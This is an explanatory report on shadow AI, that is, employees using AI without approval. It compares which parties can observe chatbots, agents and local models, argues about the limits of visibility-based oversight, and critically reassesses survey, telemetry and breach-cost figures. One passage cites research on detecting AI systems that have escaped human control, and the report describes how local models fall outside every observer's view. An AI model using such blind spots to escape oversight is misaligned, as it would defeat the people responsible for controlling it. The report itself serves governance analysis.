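# Shadow AI and the limits of oversight that depends on knowing where AI runs

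## What shadow AI is, and who needs to know where AI runs

Shadow AI is AI that people use for work without their organisation's approval. The name follows "shadow IT", the older term for hardware, software or services that employees use without the IT department's approval. A clerk who pastes a contract into a private chatbot account is using shadow AI, and so is an engineer who runs a coding assistant that nobody in security knows about. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the state body that advises organisations on computer security, warned about the practice in September 2026. One of its technical chiefs said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* that security teams should not assume they see the full picture.

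The problem extends beyond office IT. An employer's list of AI systems, an AI company's checks for misuse and a government's rules for data centres all rely on someone knowing which system runs where. How much less effective they are without that knowledge depends on who is overseeing the AI and what they are trying to oversee.

### One task, four ways to do it

Suppose a finance analyst has to turn a spreadsheet of supplier payments into a report for management, and her company has approved no tool that will do the job. Her case is ordinary, since UK employees surveyed by Microsoft reported using unapproved AI for reports, finance tasks and workplace messages. She has a company laptop (which security staff call an "endpoint") and at least four options.

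The easiest option is a chatbot. The analyst opens it in her browser, signs in with her private email address and pastes in the spreadsheet. The vendor is the company that offers a model or AI product and serves it from its own systems. Inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, happens entirely on those systems. She then copies what she likes from the answer into her report.

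She could instead install an AI agent, which is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out. She names a folder and a goal. The program sends the goal to the model, the model replies with an action such as opening the spreadsheet, and the program performs it and sends back the result. This repeats until the report is finished. The agent reaches the vendor's model through an API, an interface meant for programs, with a key that ties the traffic to an account she pays for herself. If she also wants it to query the payments database, she adds an MCP server, a small program that gives an agent access to a tool or data source through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) stresses that all of this runs with her privileges, so the agent can open or change anything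 she can.

Now suppose she keeps the agent but switches to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. She can run it herself or pay a cloud host, a company that rents out computing power or serves other developers' models, to run it for her. With most agents, switching models means changing one setting, according to Canale and Soulis. The company that trained the model has no part in the transaction.

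Or she downloads the parameters and runs the model on her laptop with a program such as Ollama or LM Studio. The model is then local, meaning that no prompt leaves the machine. The setting that pointed the agent at a cloud host now points it at an address on the laptop, and once the download finishes she could work on the spreadsheet with the network switched off.

Management might get much the same report each time.

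### Who can see what

The analyst's employer, the vendor, a cloud host and the state might each want to know about her work. What each can see depends heavily on the route. The entries below assume she uses a company-managed laptop on the office network.

| | Employer | Vendor | Cloud host | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot on a personal account** | Contact with the chatbot's site; with suitable monitoring, the upload | Account, prompts and answers | At most the vendor's overall load, if the vendor rents its machines | Nothing directly; perhaps the vendor's records on request |
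| **Agent with a personal API key** | An encrypted connection; programs, settings and commands on the laptop, if anyone checks there | Account, prompts, replies, and the tool results that the agent sends back | At most the vendor's overall load | Nothing directly; perhaps the vendor's records on request |
| **Open-weight model at a cloud host** | An encrypted connection, possibly to an unfamiliar name; the same traces on the laptop | Nothing: the model's developer does not serve it | Customer account and billing; prompts and outputs if it serves the model itself | Nothing directly; perhaps the cloud host's records on request |
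| **Local model** | No model traffic on the network; the program and model files on the laptop, if anyone checks there | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, and no vendor or host to ask |

In several cells of the table, "can see" overstates what the party can observe. Network equipment can show an employer that a laptop has opened an encrypted connection, often through a delivery network that unrelated websites share, but Canale and Soulis note that it doesn't show which program opened the connection. A vendor that could store every prompt may have promised its customers not to. A cloud host that only rents out a server, on which the customer installs the model, knows who the customer is and the size of the machine but has no ordinary reason to read the data passing through it.

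The rows still differ in who can see what. The analyst's employer can't see what she does in her private chatbot account. The vendor could read every line of it, but can't easily tell that the spreadsheet belongs to a company whose policy forbids the upload. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the same split among the companies that serve an agent. Whoever runs the model has access to inputs and outputs by default, while the provider of an outside tool learns only about the requests that reach that tool. For example, the operator of a flight-booking site would know about the booking but not the rest of the agent's job.

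The employer could see far less of the chatbot conversation than the vendor could, but with a local model it is the only one of the four that can see anything, and only because it owns the laptop. If the analyst runs the same model on a home computer, none of the four can see anything. In *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might notice AI systems that have escaped human control, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) also found that less of a set-up is visible from outside as it moves from cloud-hosted to hybrid to fully local. The most capable models run at a small number of cloud providers, so the researchers consider traffic to those providers the most reliable place to look. But the companies with access to such traces are mostly not the people watching for safety problems.

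Of the parties in the table, states are in the weakest position, since they depend almost entirely on what others tell them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains why in a related case, the systems that AI developers use inside their own companies. A regulator can learn about a public product from user reports, independent research and press coverage without the company's help, but internal use produces none of these. Shadow AI on an analyst's laptop matters far less than a laboratory's unreleased model, but a regulator is no better placed to learn about it.

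### A definition, and four cases that strain it

Published definitions of shadow IT and shadow AI differ on whether the term means technology an organisation hasn't approved or technology it doesn't know about. The NCSC's 2023 guidance, *Shadow IT*, defines shadow IT as the unknown assets that an organisation uses for business purposes, and its *Asset management* guidance refers to assets that the organisation's asset and risk processes do not account for. By 2026 the agency was describing shadow AI as technology outside an organisation's approved systems and processes, which is closer to an approval test. *What is shadow AI?*, an IBM explainer by Krantz, Jonker and McGrath (2024), combines the two by defining shadow AI as use without the "formal approval or oversight" of the IT department. The "or" is a problem because much AI use has one without the other.

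Shadow AI is AI used for work without the organisation's approval, whatever the tool and whoever pays for it. Approval is a better test than whether the AI is "unknown", because approval is a single fact about the organisation, while what is unknown differs for each observer in the table. Approval means a decision by someone entitled to make it, and it covers only what that person approved, such as a certain product, with the functions it had then, for certain kinds of work.

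The definition has to account for some awkward cases, all of which appear in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026). The paper is based on interviews in Australia with 32 managers and specialists at 27 operators of communications, energy and water services.

Several interviewees had trouble with suppliers. For example, a company might approve an accounting package, and two years later an update adds an AI assistant to it. One interviewee said vendors were in effect turning features on, and another had found the mention of AI buried in small text. Unless the company's approval expressly covers later changes, such a feature becomes shadow AI once someone uses it for work, because the company approved a product that did not contain it. The case is unusual because the employee has not bypassed anyone and may not realise that the new button calls a language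 model. The vendor knows exactly what is running, but the company's software list omits the AI even though every entry is correct.

Shadow AI can also involve using an approved tool for an unapproved purpose. Staff at one organisation were applying approved technology to data they were allowed to open, "in ways that hadn't been assessed or approved". Another interviewee gave the example of an AI analysis that reveals a colleague's salary without anyone breaking an access rule. This is shadow AI if the company approved the tool only for drafting letters, but not if it approved the tool for any purpose, in which case the fault lies in a careless approval. A search for forbidden software would miss the analysis in either case because the tool itself is approved.

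Unapproved AI use remains shadow AI when a manager knows about it and says nothing, because silence is not a decision and a head of department usually has no authority to approve software anyway. Organisations have reasons for keeping quiet. One interviewee expected to block public tools only "after we've given them a corporate-sanctioned version". Managers also often use such tools themselves. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports a US survey in which 93% of executives and senior managers did so. Some of the Australian operators instead run a formal exception process, in which a named person approves the use, however reluctantly, by accepting the risk.

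The personal phone is the easiest of the four cases to get wrong, because who owns the device doesn't determine whether its use is shadow AI. The NCSC says in *Shadow IT* that "bring your own device" arrangements are a separate matter, because under an effective policy the organisation keeps some control over its data on the employee's phone. The analyst can therefore open the company's approved assistant on her own phone, as the policy permits, without this being shadow AI. It is shadow AI if she photographs her screen and sends the picture to a private chatbot account, and no monitoring on the company's network will detect it. Interviewees in the study by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues raised this workaround, and several doubted the value of strict bans because of it.

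An employer can therefore know about AI it has not approved, such as a chatbot it tolerates. An AI feature that arrives under a blanket approval, meanwhile, may be unknown to everyone in the company. Shadow AI accounts for many of the systems an employer does not know about, but the two groups are not the same, and oversight suffers from the lack of knowledge rather than the lack of approval.

### The argument against relying on that knowledge

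The case against resting oversight on knowledge of where AI runs has five premises:

1. Some oversight works only if the overseer knows where AI runs.
2. Much AI use is unknown to at least one overseer.
3. The unknown part includes agents and local models.
4. Detection cannot close the gap at an acceptable cost.
5. The unseen part matters for risk.

Therefore, oversight that depends on knowing where AI runs cannot suffice alone.

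The first premise claims only that some safeguards depend on knowing where AI runs. Chan and colleagues use "visibility" for information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and they consider it critical to judging existing rules and holding anyone accountable. The NCSC makes the point more bluntly in the line ITPro used as a headline, *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*. For example, an AI inventory, an organisation's list of the AI systems it uses with their purposes and owners, covers only what someone has entered. A vendor can suspend only the accounts it serves. Compute governance, meaning rules that act through chips, data centres or amounts of computation, requires somebody to know about the hardware. The premise does not cover safeguards such as requiring a second signature on large payments, which protects a company whether a clerk or an AI agent prepared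 the payment.

Every row of the table contains a party that sees nothing, so the second premise, read literally, is almost too easy to satisfy. It matters only when that party's own safeguard depends on the missing information. For example, the analyst's chatbot account defeats her employer's rules on data but leaves the vendor's checks for misuse intact.

That is why the third premise is included. If the hidden part consisted only of chatbot conversations, some vendor could still check every one of them, and a person would stand between each answer and its effects. With a local model, no vendor can check the conversations, and an agent can act without a person reviewing its output first. The sources disagree on whether either is common in the hidden part. The interviewees of Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues reported no unapproved agents, while Canale and Soulis describe agents as already running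 on company laptops, often outside any inventory.

To reject the fourth premise, someone need only believe that detection can work well enough for its purpose, even if imperfectly, and that its benefits can justify its drawbacks. Besides expense, those drawbacks include surveillance and false alarms that interrupt people who have done nothing wrong. A few companies dominate the market for rented computing power, so monitoring their customers would, as Chan and colleagues warn, amount to monitoring much of society. Such monitoring might be wrong even if a state could carry it out.

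A sceptic could accept all of this except the fifth premise. Thousands of undetected uses of AI to correct the grammar in emails may matter less than one undetected agent with access to a payments database, and some of the Australian interviewees described the incidents they knew of as benign. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues answer that an organisation that sees no harm from small breaches gets used to them and is then slower to react to a large one. The disagreement is partly about how much weight to give harm that has not happened yet.

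Without the third premise, the argument is weaker, because employers often can't see where AI runs but vendors could make up for much of that. Without the fourth, it becomes a case for buying better detectors. Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is modest, because "alone" allows that inventories, vendor monitoring and hardware rules may still be well worth having.

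## How much unapproved AI use there is, and how far the figures can be trusted

Published estimates of how many employees use AI without approval range from about a fifth to two-thirds. Part of the spread reflects real differences in use, because the surveys covered different countries and kinds of company over about 18 months in which AI use grew quickly. Much of the rest arises because the survey questions covered different things. None of the figures comes from a national statistics office, and most come from companies that sell something to employers worried about unapproved AI use.

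### Five surveys and what they counted

The survey with the least commercial interest behind it is an academic one, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and those with jobs answered extra questions about AI at work. Researchers from the University of Melbourne ran the study independently, though KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI, helped pay for it.

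The other four are commercial. BlackFog, whose results appear in IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026), sells software that stops data from leaving a company. Lenovo, covered in HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, sells computers and workplace IT services. PagerDuty, whose survey Janke (2026) presents on the company's blog in *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization*, sells software for running IT operations. Cybernews is a technology news site, but the release for its survey, which Journal of Accountancy reported, quoted the head of product at nexos.ai, which sells AI tools to businesses. These companies have an interest in high numbers, and they chose which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong.

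| Survey | Who answered, and when | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who use AI at work, 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | Had used AI in ways that break workplace policies or guidelines | 44% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | The same employees | Had avoided revealing that they used AI in their work | 61% |
| BlackFog | 2,000 employees at UK and US companies with over 500 staff, November 2025 | Use AI tools that their employer has not approved | 49% |
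| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time employees at organisations with at least 1,000 workers, 12 countries, December 2025 and January 2026 | Use AI outside the IT department's governance | One-fifth to one-third |
| PagerDuty | 1,250 office staff outside IT, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, four countries, April 2026 | Had used AI at work while believing that company policy did not permit it | 66% |
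| Cybernews | Over 1,000 US employees | Use AI tools that their company has not formally approved | 59% |

BlackFog and Cybernews would count a finance analyst who pastes supplier payments into her private chatbot account, because her company never approved the tool. Lenovo would also count her, because its test is use "outside the influence and governance of the IT function", in the wording of Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. But that test would also include a research laboratory that runs its own AI systems with the board's full approval. PagerDuty would count the analyst only if she thought the rules forbade what she was doing. Gillespie and colleagues would count her as breaking policy only if her company had a policy, and just two in five of the employees they surveyed said that their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative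 AI. Of all these figures, only the 61% would include a colleague who uses the company's approved assistant and keeps quiet about it.

Managers also know about some unapproved AI use. Among the Cybernews respondents who had put possibly sensitive information into unapproved tools, 57% said that their direct manager knew about the tools and supported their use. Only 10% of all respondents said that their company strictly prohibited shadow AI. Many of the 59% who used unapproved tools were therefore not breaking any explicit ban, and often had a manager who knew.

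The 44% is a share of employees who use AI at work, though writers on shadow AI often quote it as a share of "employees". Gillespie and colleagues gave employees who use AI a list of behaviours and asked how often they had done each. For breaking policies or guidelines, 56% answered never, 13% rarely, and 31% sometimes or more often. The 44% combines the last two groups, so it includes people who did it once. Another 27% of employees never use AI at work. If the 44% holds for everybody else, about 32% of all employees have broken an AI policy or guideline, and about 23% do so more than rarely.

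Even those lower figures don't measure shadow AI exactly. They include someone who feeds customer records to an approved assistant against the rules, but not someone who uses a private account at a company without rules. Much AI use is also hard to classify. Of the same employees, 70% said they used free public AI tools for work, and 56% said they had used AI tools at work without knowing whether it was allowed. Some of the 70% must have had permission, but how many is unknown.

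Of the five, BlackFog's question fits the definition of shadow AI best, but its results show that the word "tool" is ambiguous. About a third of respondents (34%) used free versions of tools that their company had approved. An employee who uses the free version of a chatbot when her company has bought the business version may or may not call it an unapproved tool. And 51% had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval, slightly more than the 49% who used unapproved tools at all, so at least a few people must have connected an approved tool without permission.

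The commercial surveys also seem to have sampled unusually keen users of AI. Only 1% of Lenovo's sample never used AI for work, and 86% of BlackFog's used it at least weekly. In the Melbourne study, 27% never used it and 31% used it at least weekly. Some of the gap is due to timing and the commercial surveys' focus on large employers. But in the 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed twice, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67% in two years, so a jump to 99% about a year later is hard to believe for an ordinary workforce. People who fill in online surveys are probably more comfortable with software than their colleagues are. If so, they are also more likely to have tried an unapproved tool, and the surveys' percentages are too high for the workforce as a whole.

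PagerDuty's 66% is also doubtful because 48% of the employees who had used AI outside company policy said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. If both figures were right, nearly a third of office staff at large companies would have faced such consequences over AI. That seems far too many, and it suggests that some respondents read the questions loosely or clicked through them. Janke also describes the 66% once as a share of office professionals and once as a share of workers who have used AI, which are different groups.

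### What usage records add

Telemetry, meaning usage data that software or networks record, does not depend on what people remember or admit. It can show that an employee opened a chatbot with a private account, but not whether her employer had agreed to it.

The most widely repeated figure on shadow AI in 2026 is misleading because it covers all AI use, including the use of tools that employers bought and told people to use. It comes from the annual report on data breaches by Verizon, the American telecoms company, which draws on data from almost a hundred organisations. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) classes 45% of employees as regular users of AI "(authorized or not)" on their corporate devices, up from 15% the year before.

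The distortion began in Verizon's own press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). The summary at the top says employee use of unapproved "shadow AI" tripled to 45%, but the text below gives the rise from 15% to 45% as one in frequent use of AI tools. Journalists repeated the summary's version. Verdict, a business news site, reported that the share of employees using shadow AI had jumped from 15% to 45% and that 67% of "these users" connected through non-corporate accounts. A web page of statistics, now titled *49% of Employees Use AI Tools Their Employer Has Not Sanctioned*, made the same claim but later withdrew it, explaining that Verizon's series tracks how often people use AI, not whether their employer approves. The page now gives BlackFog's 49% instead, labelled as a vendor's survey.

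Verizon's numbers allow a rough estimate of something closer to shadow AI. A company with 1,000 employees that matched the averages would have had 150 regular AI users in the first year and 450 in the second. Verizon also found that 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts, slightly less than a year earlier. If those shares hold among regular users, about 300 of the 450 were on personal accounts, compared with a little over 100 the year before. So regular use through personal accounts probably did about triple, as the news reports said, but they overstated its level by about half.

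Even the 300 is approximate. A company may permit personal accounts or have no rule about them. Conversely, an employee who signs up to an unapproved transcription service with her work email address looks like a corporate user. Verizon's figures cover only corporate devices, so they miss employees' own phones and home computers. CyberSensus' *The Report That Keeps Moving the Same Direction* attributes both the 45% and the 67% to browser telemetry from a security vendor called Keep Aware, so the figures may also miss much of what happens outside the browser.

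Verizon's one direct finding on shadow AI is that it was the third most common non-malicious insider action detected by data loss prevention software, which flags sensitive data leaving a company, and that its share had quadrupled in a year. But the finding is based on alerts, which increase when more employees upload files, when the same employees upload more often, or when companies tune the software to look for AI sites. It therefore doesn't show how many employees use shadow AI.

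Other telemetry figures look larger than the survey figures because they use different units. According to the web page that corrected the Verizon claim, close to three-quarters of companies' ChatGPT usage in records from Harmonic Security, another vendor, was on personal accounts. The headline finding of 2026 research by Akamai, a network and security company, was that nearly half of enterprise AI use bypasses corporate security. Both figures are shares of use, so one heavy user can count for more than twenty colleagues who each use a chatbot once a month. The analyst firm Gartner, cited on the same web page, found that 69% of organisations suspected or had confirmed that staff used prohibited public AI tools. This figure counts organisations, so one employee is enough for an organisation of 50,000 people to be included.

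### Whether people admit it

All the surveys depend on people admitting something that might get them into trouble. Gillespie and colleagues warn that their figures may therefore be too low, even though the survey was anonymous. Psychologists call this social desirability bias, the tendency of people to adjust their answers towards what others would approve of.

In *Underreporting of AI use* (2024), the main attempt to measure this bias for AI, Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students the same questions about their own use of AI and their peers' use. They reasoned that students who were embarrassed to admit their own use would have no reason to be embarrassed about their peers' use. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. When the researchers showed both figures to a separate group of people and asked them to explain the gap in their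 own words, the most common explanation was that students don't want to admit using AI. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas concludes that the true figure is much closer to 90% than to 60%, but concedes that nobody can be sure without records of what the students did on their computers.

KQED, a public broadcaster, objected in its report on the study that students may overestimate how much their peers use AI. A classmate who has ChatGPT open in every lecture is easy to remember. Asking a second group of people to explain the gap doesn't settle this, because they have no more access to the facts than the first group had.

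The gap doesn't always appear. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that students at a liberal arts college estimated, on average, that 64.5% of their peers used AI regularly, while 62.0% reported using it at least occasionally themselves. The two questions didn't match exactly, since the first was about schoolwork and the second could include other uses. Still, a difference of 2.5 points is much smaller than one of 30. Perhaps the stigma was weaker at that college, or its students were better at guessing how many of their peers used AI.

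The Melbourne data on employees show a pattern similar to the student result. Of the employees who used AI, 47% said they had used it in ways that could be considered inappropriate, and 63% had seen or heard of others doing so. The second figure would be higher than the first even if everybody told the truth, because many people can know about the same colleague's misuse, so the 16-point difference is not a reliable measure of dishonesty.

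Office surveys can also overstate AI use because, as Imas points out, employees who avoid AI may claim to use it more than they do where management encourages it. Someone at such a company might exaggerate how much she uses AI while hiding that she prefers an unapproved tool, so the net effect on a shadow AI survey is hard to predict. Uncertainty about the rules adds error in both directions. In PagerDuty's survey, 29% of employees who used AI for work said they might conceal it because they were unsure whether it was permitted, and employees who don't know the rules can't reliably report whether they have broken them.

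Survey answers may also be wrong because people misremember how they use AI. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared what 52 people said about their AI use with the chat records they donated, and only 12 correctly named their most common kind of use. The study covered personal questions put to chatbots, so it doesn't translate directly into an error rate for surveys about work. It is still a reason to distrust any survey answer that depends on people recalling how often they did a particular thing with AI.

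The surveys probably understate unapproved AI use among the people who answered them. The size of the understatement is unknown, and multiplying a workplace figure by the ratio found among 338 students would be guesswork. The commercial samples also include too many AI enthusiasts, which pushes their figures up.

### What the $670,000 figure means

The consequences of unapproved AI use matter more than how often it happens, but the evidence on them is thinner. Canale and Soulis recount that Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. In Verizon's data, source code was the most common type of material that employees submitted to outside AI models. Such uploads do not necessarily cause losses, though. For losses, almost everyone cites the same figure, that shadow AI adds $670,000 to the cost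 of a data breach.

In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, the average breach cost $4.74 million at organisations with a high level of shadow AI and $4.07 million at those with a low level or none, a difference of $670,000. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. The interviewees estimated what the breach had cost in detection, notification, response and lost business. IBM, which sells security and AI governance software, sponsored the study and analysed the results.

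This compares two groups of companies, and the breaches in the first group need not have involved AI. In IBM's separate figures for shadow AI, one organisation in five said it had suffered a security incident involving it, and those breaches cost $4.63 million on average, against $4.44 million for all breaches. The difference is about $190,000, less than a third of the widely quoted one.

Reporters have mixed up the two comparisons. VentureBeat (2025) called $4.63 million "nearly 16% more" than $4.44 million, but it is about 4% more; the 16% comes from the comparison between companies. Journal of Accountancy wrote that a breach costs $670,000 more if shadow AI rather than sanctioned AI caused it. In IBM's figures for a similar comparison, breaches that involved an attack on an organisation's own AI averaged $4.46 million, compared with $4.63 million, so the difference would be about $170,000.

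Shadow AI could still be what makes breaches more expensive at companies that have a lot of it. IBM found that breaches involving shadow AI took longer to find and contain, which could explain the higher cost, but the difference was small (247 days compared with 241). The cost per stolen record also weakens the explanation, because it was lower in shadow AI incidents than in breaches generally for most kinds of data: employee records, intellectual property, anonymised customer data and other corporate data. Records of customers' personal information cost slightly more ($166 against $160).

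A more likely explanation for much of the gap is that companies with a lot of shadow AI have other problems too. IBM made the same kind of comparison for other factors, one at a time. Breaches cost $740,000 more at organisations with highly complex security systems, $800,000 more where supply chain breaches were a major factor, and $1.57 million more where security skills were in short supply. Together with the shadow AI gap, these add up to almost $3.8 million, most of the cost of an average breach, so the gaps clearly overlap. A company that is short of security staff will probably have more unapproved AI and slower clean-ups, and its extra costs count towards every one of these comparisons.

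The sorting of companies into "high" and "low" is also doubtful, because an organisation can report only the shadow AI it has noticed. Only 37% of the organisations had AI governance policies, and 34% of those regularly audited for unsanctioned AI, or about one organisation in eight overall, so many of the companies in the "low level or none" group may never have looked for it. An expensive breach brings in investigators who do look, so the high cost could be the reason a company knows about its shadow AI.

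IBM warns in its report that the sample was not scientific, that margins of error can't be calculated for it, and that factors left out of the analysis might explain some of the results. Every organisation in the study had already suffered a breach, so the study can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely. That is the more important question for the fifth premise, that the unseen part matters for risk.

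IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The share of security incidents involving shadow AI more than doubled, to 43%, and the average cost of those breaches rose, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site. But IBM's report also shows that the average cost of all breaches rose by 12% to a record $4.99 million, so breaches involving shadow AI would have become more expensive even if nothing about shadow AI had changed. The share may have doubled because companies used more AI, since Verizon found that AI use tripled over roughly the same period. It could also have risen because companies learned to ask about AI when they investigate a breach, or because IBM recruits a different set of organisations every year. Some real increase seems likely, but these figures don't establish that the risk doubled.

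### The range

The evidence suggests that about a fifth to a half of employees at large companies use AI for work without approval, and a third is a reasonable single guess. The low end comes from the bottom of Lenovo's estimate and from the Melbourne study, where 23% of employees break AI policies more than rarely. The high end is BlackFog's 49%. Three measures fall close to a third: the 32% of all employees who have ever broken an AI policy, the top of Lenovo's estimate, and the roughly 30% who regularly use AI through personal accounts, according to Verizon's figures. Some of their agreement is coincidence, since they measure different things.

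The Cybernews and PagerDuty results lie above the range. They may well be right for some workplaces. But PagerDuty counts anyone who has ever used unapproved AI, and its figures for discipline are hard to believe, while Cybernews includes much use that managers knew about and supported. Across a whole workforce, including people who rarely touch a computer, the share is probably below a third. The Melbourne figures are also two years old. AI use has grown a lot since then, but so has the supply of approved tools, and the slight fall in Verizon's share of users on personal accounts suggests that those tools have begun to limit unapproved use.

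Nearly all of this seems to concern chatbots. In the Melbourne study, 73% of employees who used AI named general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT among their main ones, far more than named anything else, but the list they chose from had no option for agents or local models. The commercial surveys asked about "AI tools" without separating the types, and Verizon counted people logging in to AI services. Canale and Soulis describe the first wave of shadow AI as employees pasting text into a chatbot in a browser, where network controls could detect it. Only BlackFog's finding that 51% had connected AI tools to other work systems without approval suggests use beyond chatbots, and those connections could be anything from a calendar plug-in to an agent with access to the payments database.

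These figures therefore give decent support to the argument's second premise, that much AI use is unknown to at least one overseer, when the overseer is the employer. This holds even allowing for managers who know about the use and say nothing. The figures give almost no support to the third premise, because an employee who runs an open-weight model on her own laptop would give BlackFog the same answer as one who asks ChatGPT to fix a paragraph.

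## Why employees go around approval, and what bans and approved tools change

Employees were using unapproved software long before they had AI chatbots. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper et al., 2019) reviews 107 papers on the practice, published between 2000 and 2018. Most of them describe employees who turn to unapproved tools because the official ones get in the way of their work, and managers now explain shadow AI the same way. The papers contain much less about what makes employees stop.

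### What shadow IT research found

The two most common causes, each cited in 41% of the papers, were official systems that fell short and IT departments that did not understand what the rest of the business needed. The motivation of individual employees and the example of their colleagues came next (30%), followed by slow IT departments and technology that had become easy to get (21% each). *Shadow IT*, a short overview by Haag and Eckhardt (2017), emphasizes how easy the technology is to get. Cloud services are free or charge by use, and employees can open them on their own laptops or phones.

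These percentages are shares of papers that mention a cause, so they reflect what researchers looked into rather than what motivates most employees. The evidence also comes mostly from interviews. Of the 107 papers, 63 were qualitative, 16 were quantitative and 22 had no data. Only five used experiments.

Silic and Back (2014), in *Shadow IT - A view from behind the curtain*, looked at software records as well as people's accounts. The unapproved programs employees used most were mundane: "greynet" applications (such as messaging and file-sharing programs that users install on a company network themselves), apps for handling content, and small utilities. Four of the nine organisations they asked about rules had no policy on shadow IT.

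Productivity gains and security risks each appear in a third of the papers that Klotz and colleagues reviewed. Employees finished their own tasks faster and preferred tools they had chosen or built. At one company, staff worked without the IT department to create a web platform where sales representatives and engineers could produce construction drawings, schedule orders and calculate prices. In a 2016 dissertation on shadow IT, Haag also emphasises that users mean well and often do some good.

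Unapproved systems tend to cause problems for people other than their users. They duplicated official systems, held data that contradicted the official data, and often depended on a single employee who might leave. In one study in the review, all ten IT managers brought up security threats, but only four of the ten business managers did. Benefits to the organisation were also harder to find than benefits to the user. Klotz and colleagues report that the expected economic benefits appeared in only a few cases, such as lower transport costs at one company.

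### Do executives "vastly underestimate" it?

The most quoted line in the review is that chief information officers (CIOs) vastly underestimate how much shadow IT there is. Klotz and colleagues make this remark in the introduction and cite a trade-press article for it. Canale and Soulis wrongly present it as a conclusion drawn from the 107 papers. An article with the same title, TechCentral.ie's *CIOs vastly underestimate extent of shadow IT* (2015), reports figures from Cisco, a maker of network equipment.

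Cisco's *Shadow IT and the CIO Dilemma* reports that IT departments at Cisco's large customers guessed their companies used 51 cloud services on average, while network records showed 730. A gap that wide is unlikely to be only a measurement artefact. But the count gives a website that one employee tried the same weight as one that thousands rely on. Cisco also didn't separate services the CIO had never heard of from those the CIO knew about but hadn't authorised. The post ends by recommending a Cisco assessment as the first step towards regaining control.

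Cisco predicted that the true number of services would soon be 20 times what IT departments guessed. In a later round, CIO Dive reported, IT departments guessed 91 and Cisco counted 1,120, about 12 times as many. The number of services had grown as predicted, but the guesses had grown faster. An analyst at the research firm Forrester disputed Cisco's figures and estimated shadow IT at 30% to 40% on average.

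There is decent evidence that IT departments underestimated cloud service use around 2015, but it comes from one company's customers, and 107 studies did not establish it.

### What happened to 27 systems after discovery

An employer that finds an unapproved system has to decide what to do with it. Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2020), in *Leaving the Shadow*, reconstructed 27 such cases from 35 interviews with people who had built, used or overseen the systems. The 17 organisations all had their headquarters in Germany or Switzerland.

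| Outcome | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down without a replacement | 4 | On-board computers that routed a recycling firm's trucks |
| Replaced by another system | 11 | A home-made database for planning at an IT service company |
| Kept, with the IT department in charge | 4 | A system that delivered market data inside a mid-sized bank |
| Kept, with the business unit in charge | 8 | A disaster simulation at a reinsurance company |

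Fifteen of the 27 systems were discontinued after discovery, and survival seems to have depended on quality. Among the 22 systems that fit recurring patterns, every discontinued system had both technical faults and what the researchers call social ones, such as dependence on a single developer or supplier. None of the survivors had either. The recycling firm's computers, for example, ran on an outdated version of Windows, and the software company behind them went bankrupt. The IT department tended to take over good systems where IT policies were strict, while the business units that created them usually kept them where policies were relaxed.

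Fürstenau and colleagues asked people to look back, although writers on shadow AI cite the study as if it had followed the systems over time. Somebody explaining why a system was shut down will naturally remember its faults. The sample also includes only systems that people were willing to talk about, which probably leaves out the most embarrassing ones.

### Shadow AI at 27 Australian infrastructure operators

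The closest equivalent for AI is an interview study that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, conducted with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. Between December 2025 and April 2026, they interviewed 32 people from ten water and sewerage organisations, ten energy companies and seven communications companies, for 45 to 60 minutes each. More than half were executives or senior managers, and one worked in security and risk.

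Interviewees at 26 of the 27 organisations described shadow AI as common. One interviewee guessed that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used it. Staff mostly used it to draft and summarise documents, look up regulations and get help with code. One organisation's logs also recorded a huge volume of documents going into ChatGPT. At other organisations, employees had shared engineering drawings, regulatory submissions and, in one case, code that contained personal information.

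The researchers sorted the explanations into seven drivers. The most obvious were that the tools save time and that everybody already has them. Staff also looked for their own tools when the approved ones could not handle the company's old and scattered data. Approval procedures had gaps, since they covered products rather than uses and some administrators could install anything without asking. Many organisations also admitted that they knew little about AI and had given staff little guidance.

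Money and planning cycles mattered more than they would at an ordinary company. Regulated utilities budget years ahead, and interviewees mentioned five-year plans and four-year regulatory periods. A utility that didn't foresee chatbots in its last plan may have no budget for them, while an employee can buy a subscription immediately. At one operator, employees paid for their own subscriptions until the company could provide Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

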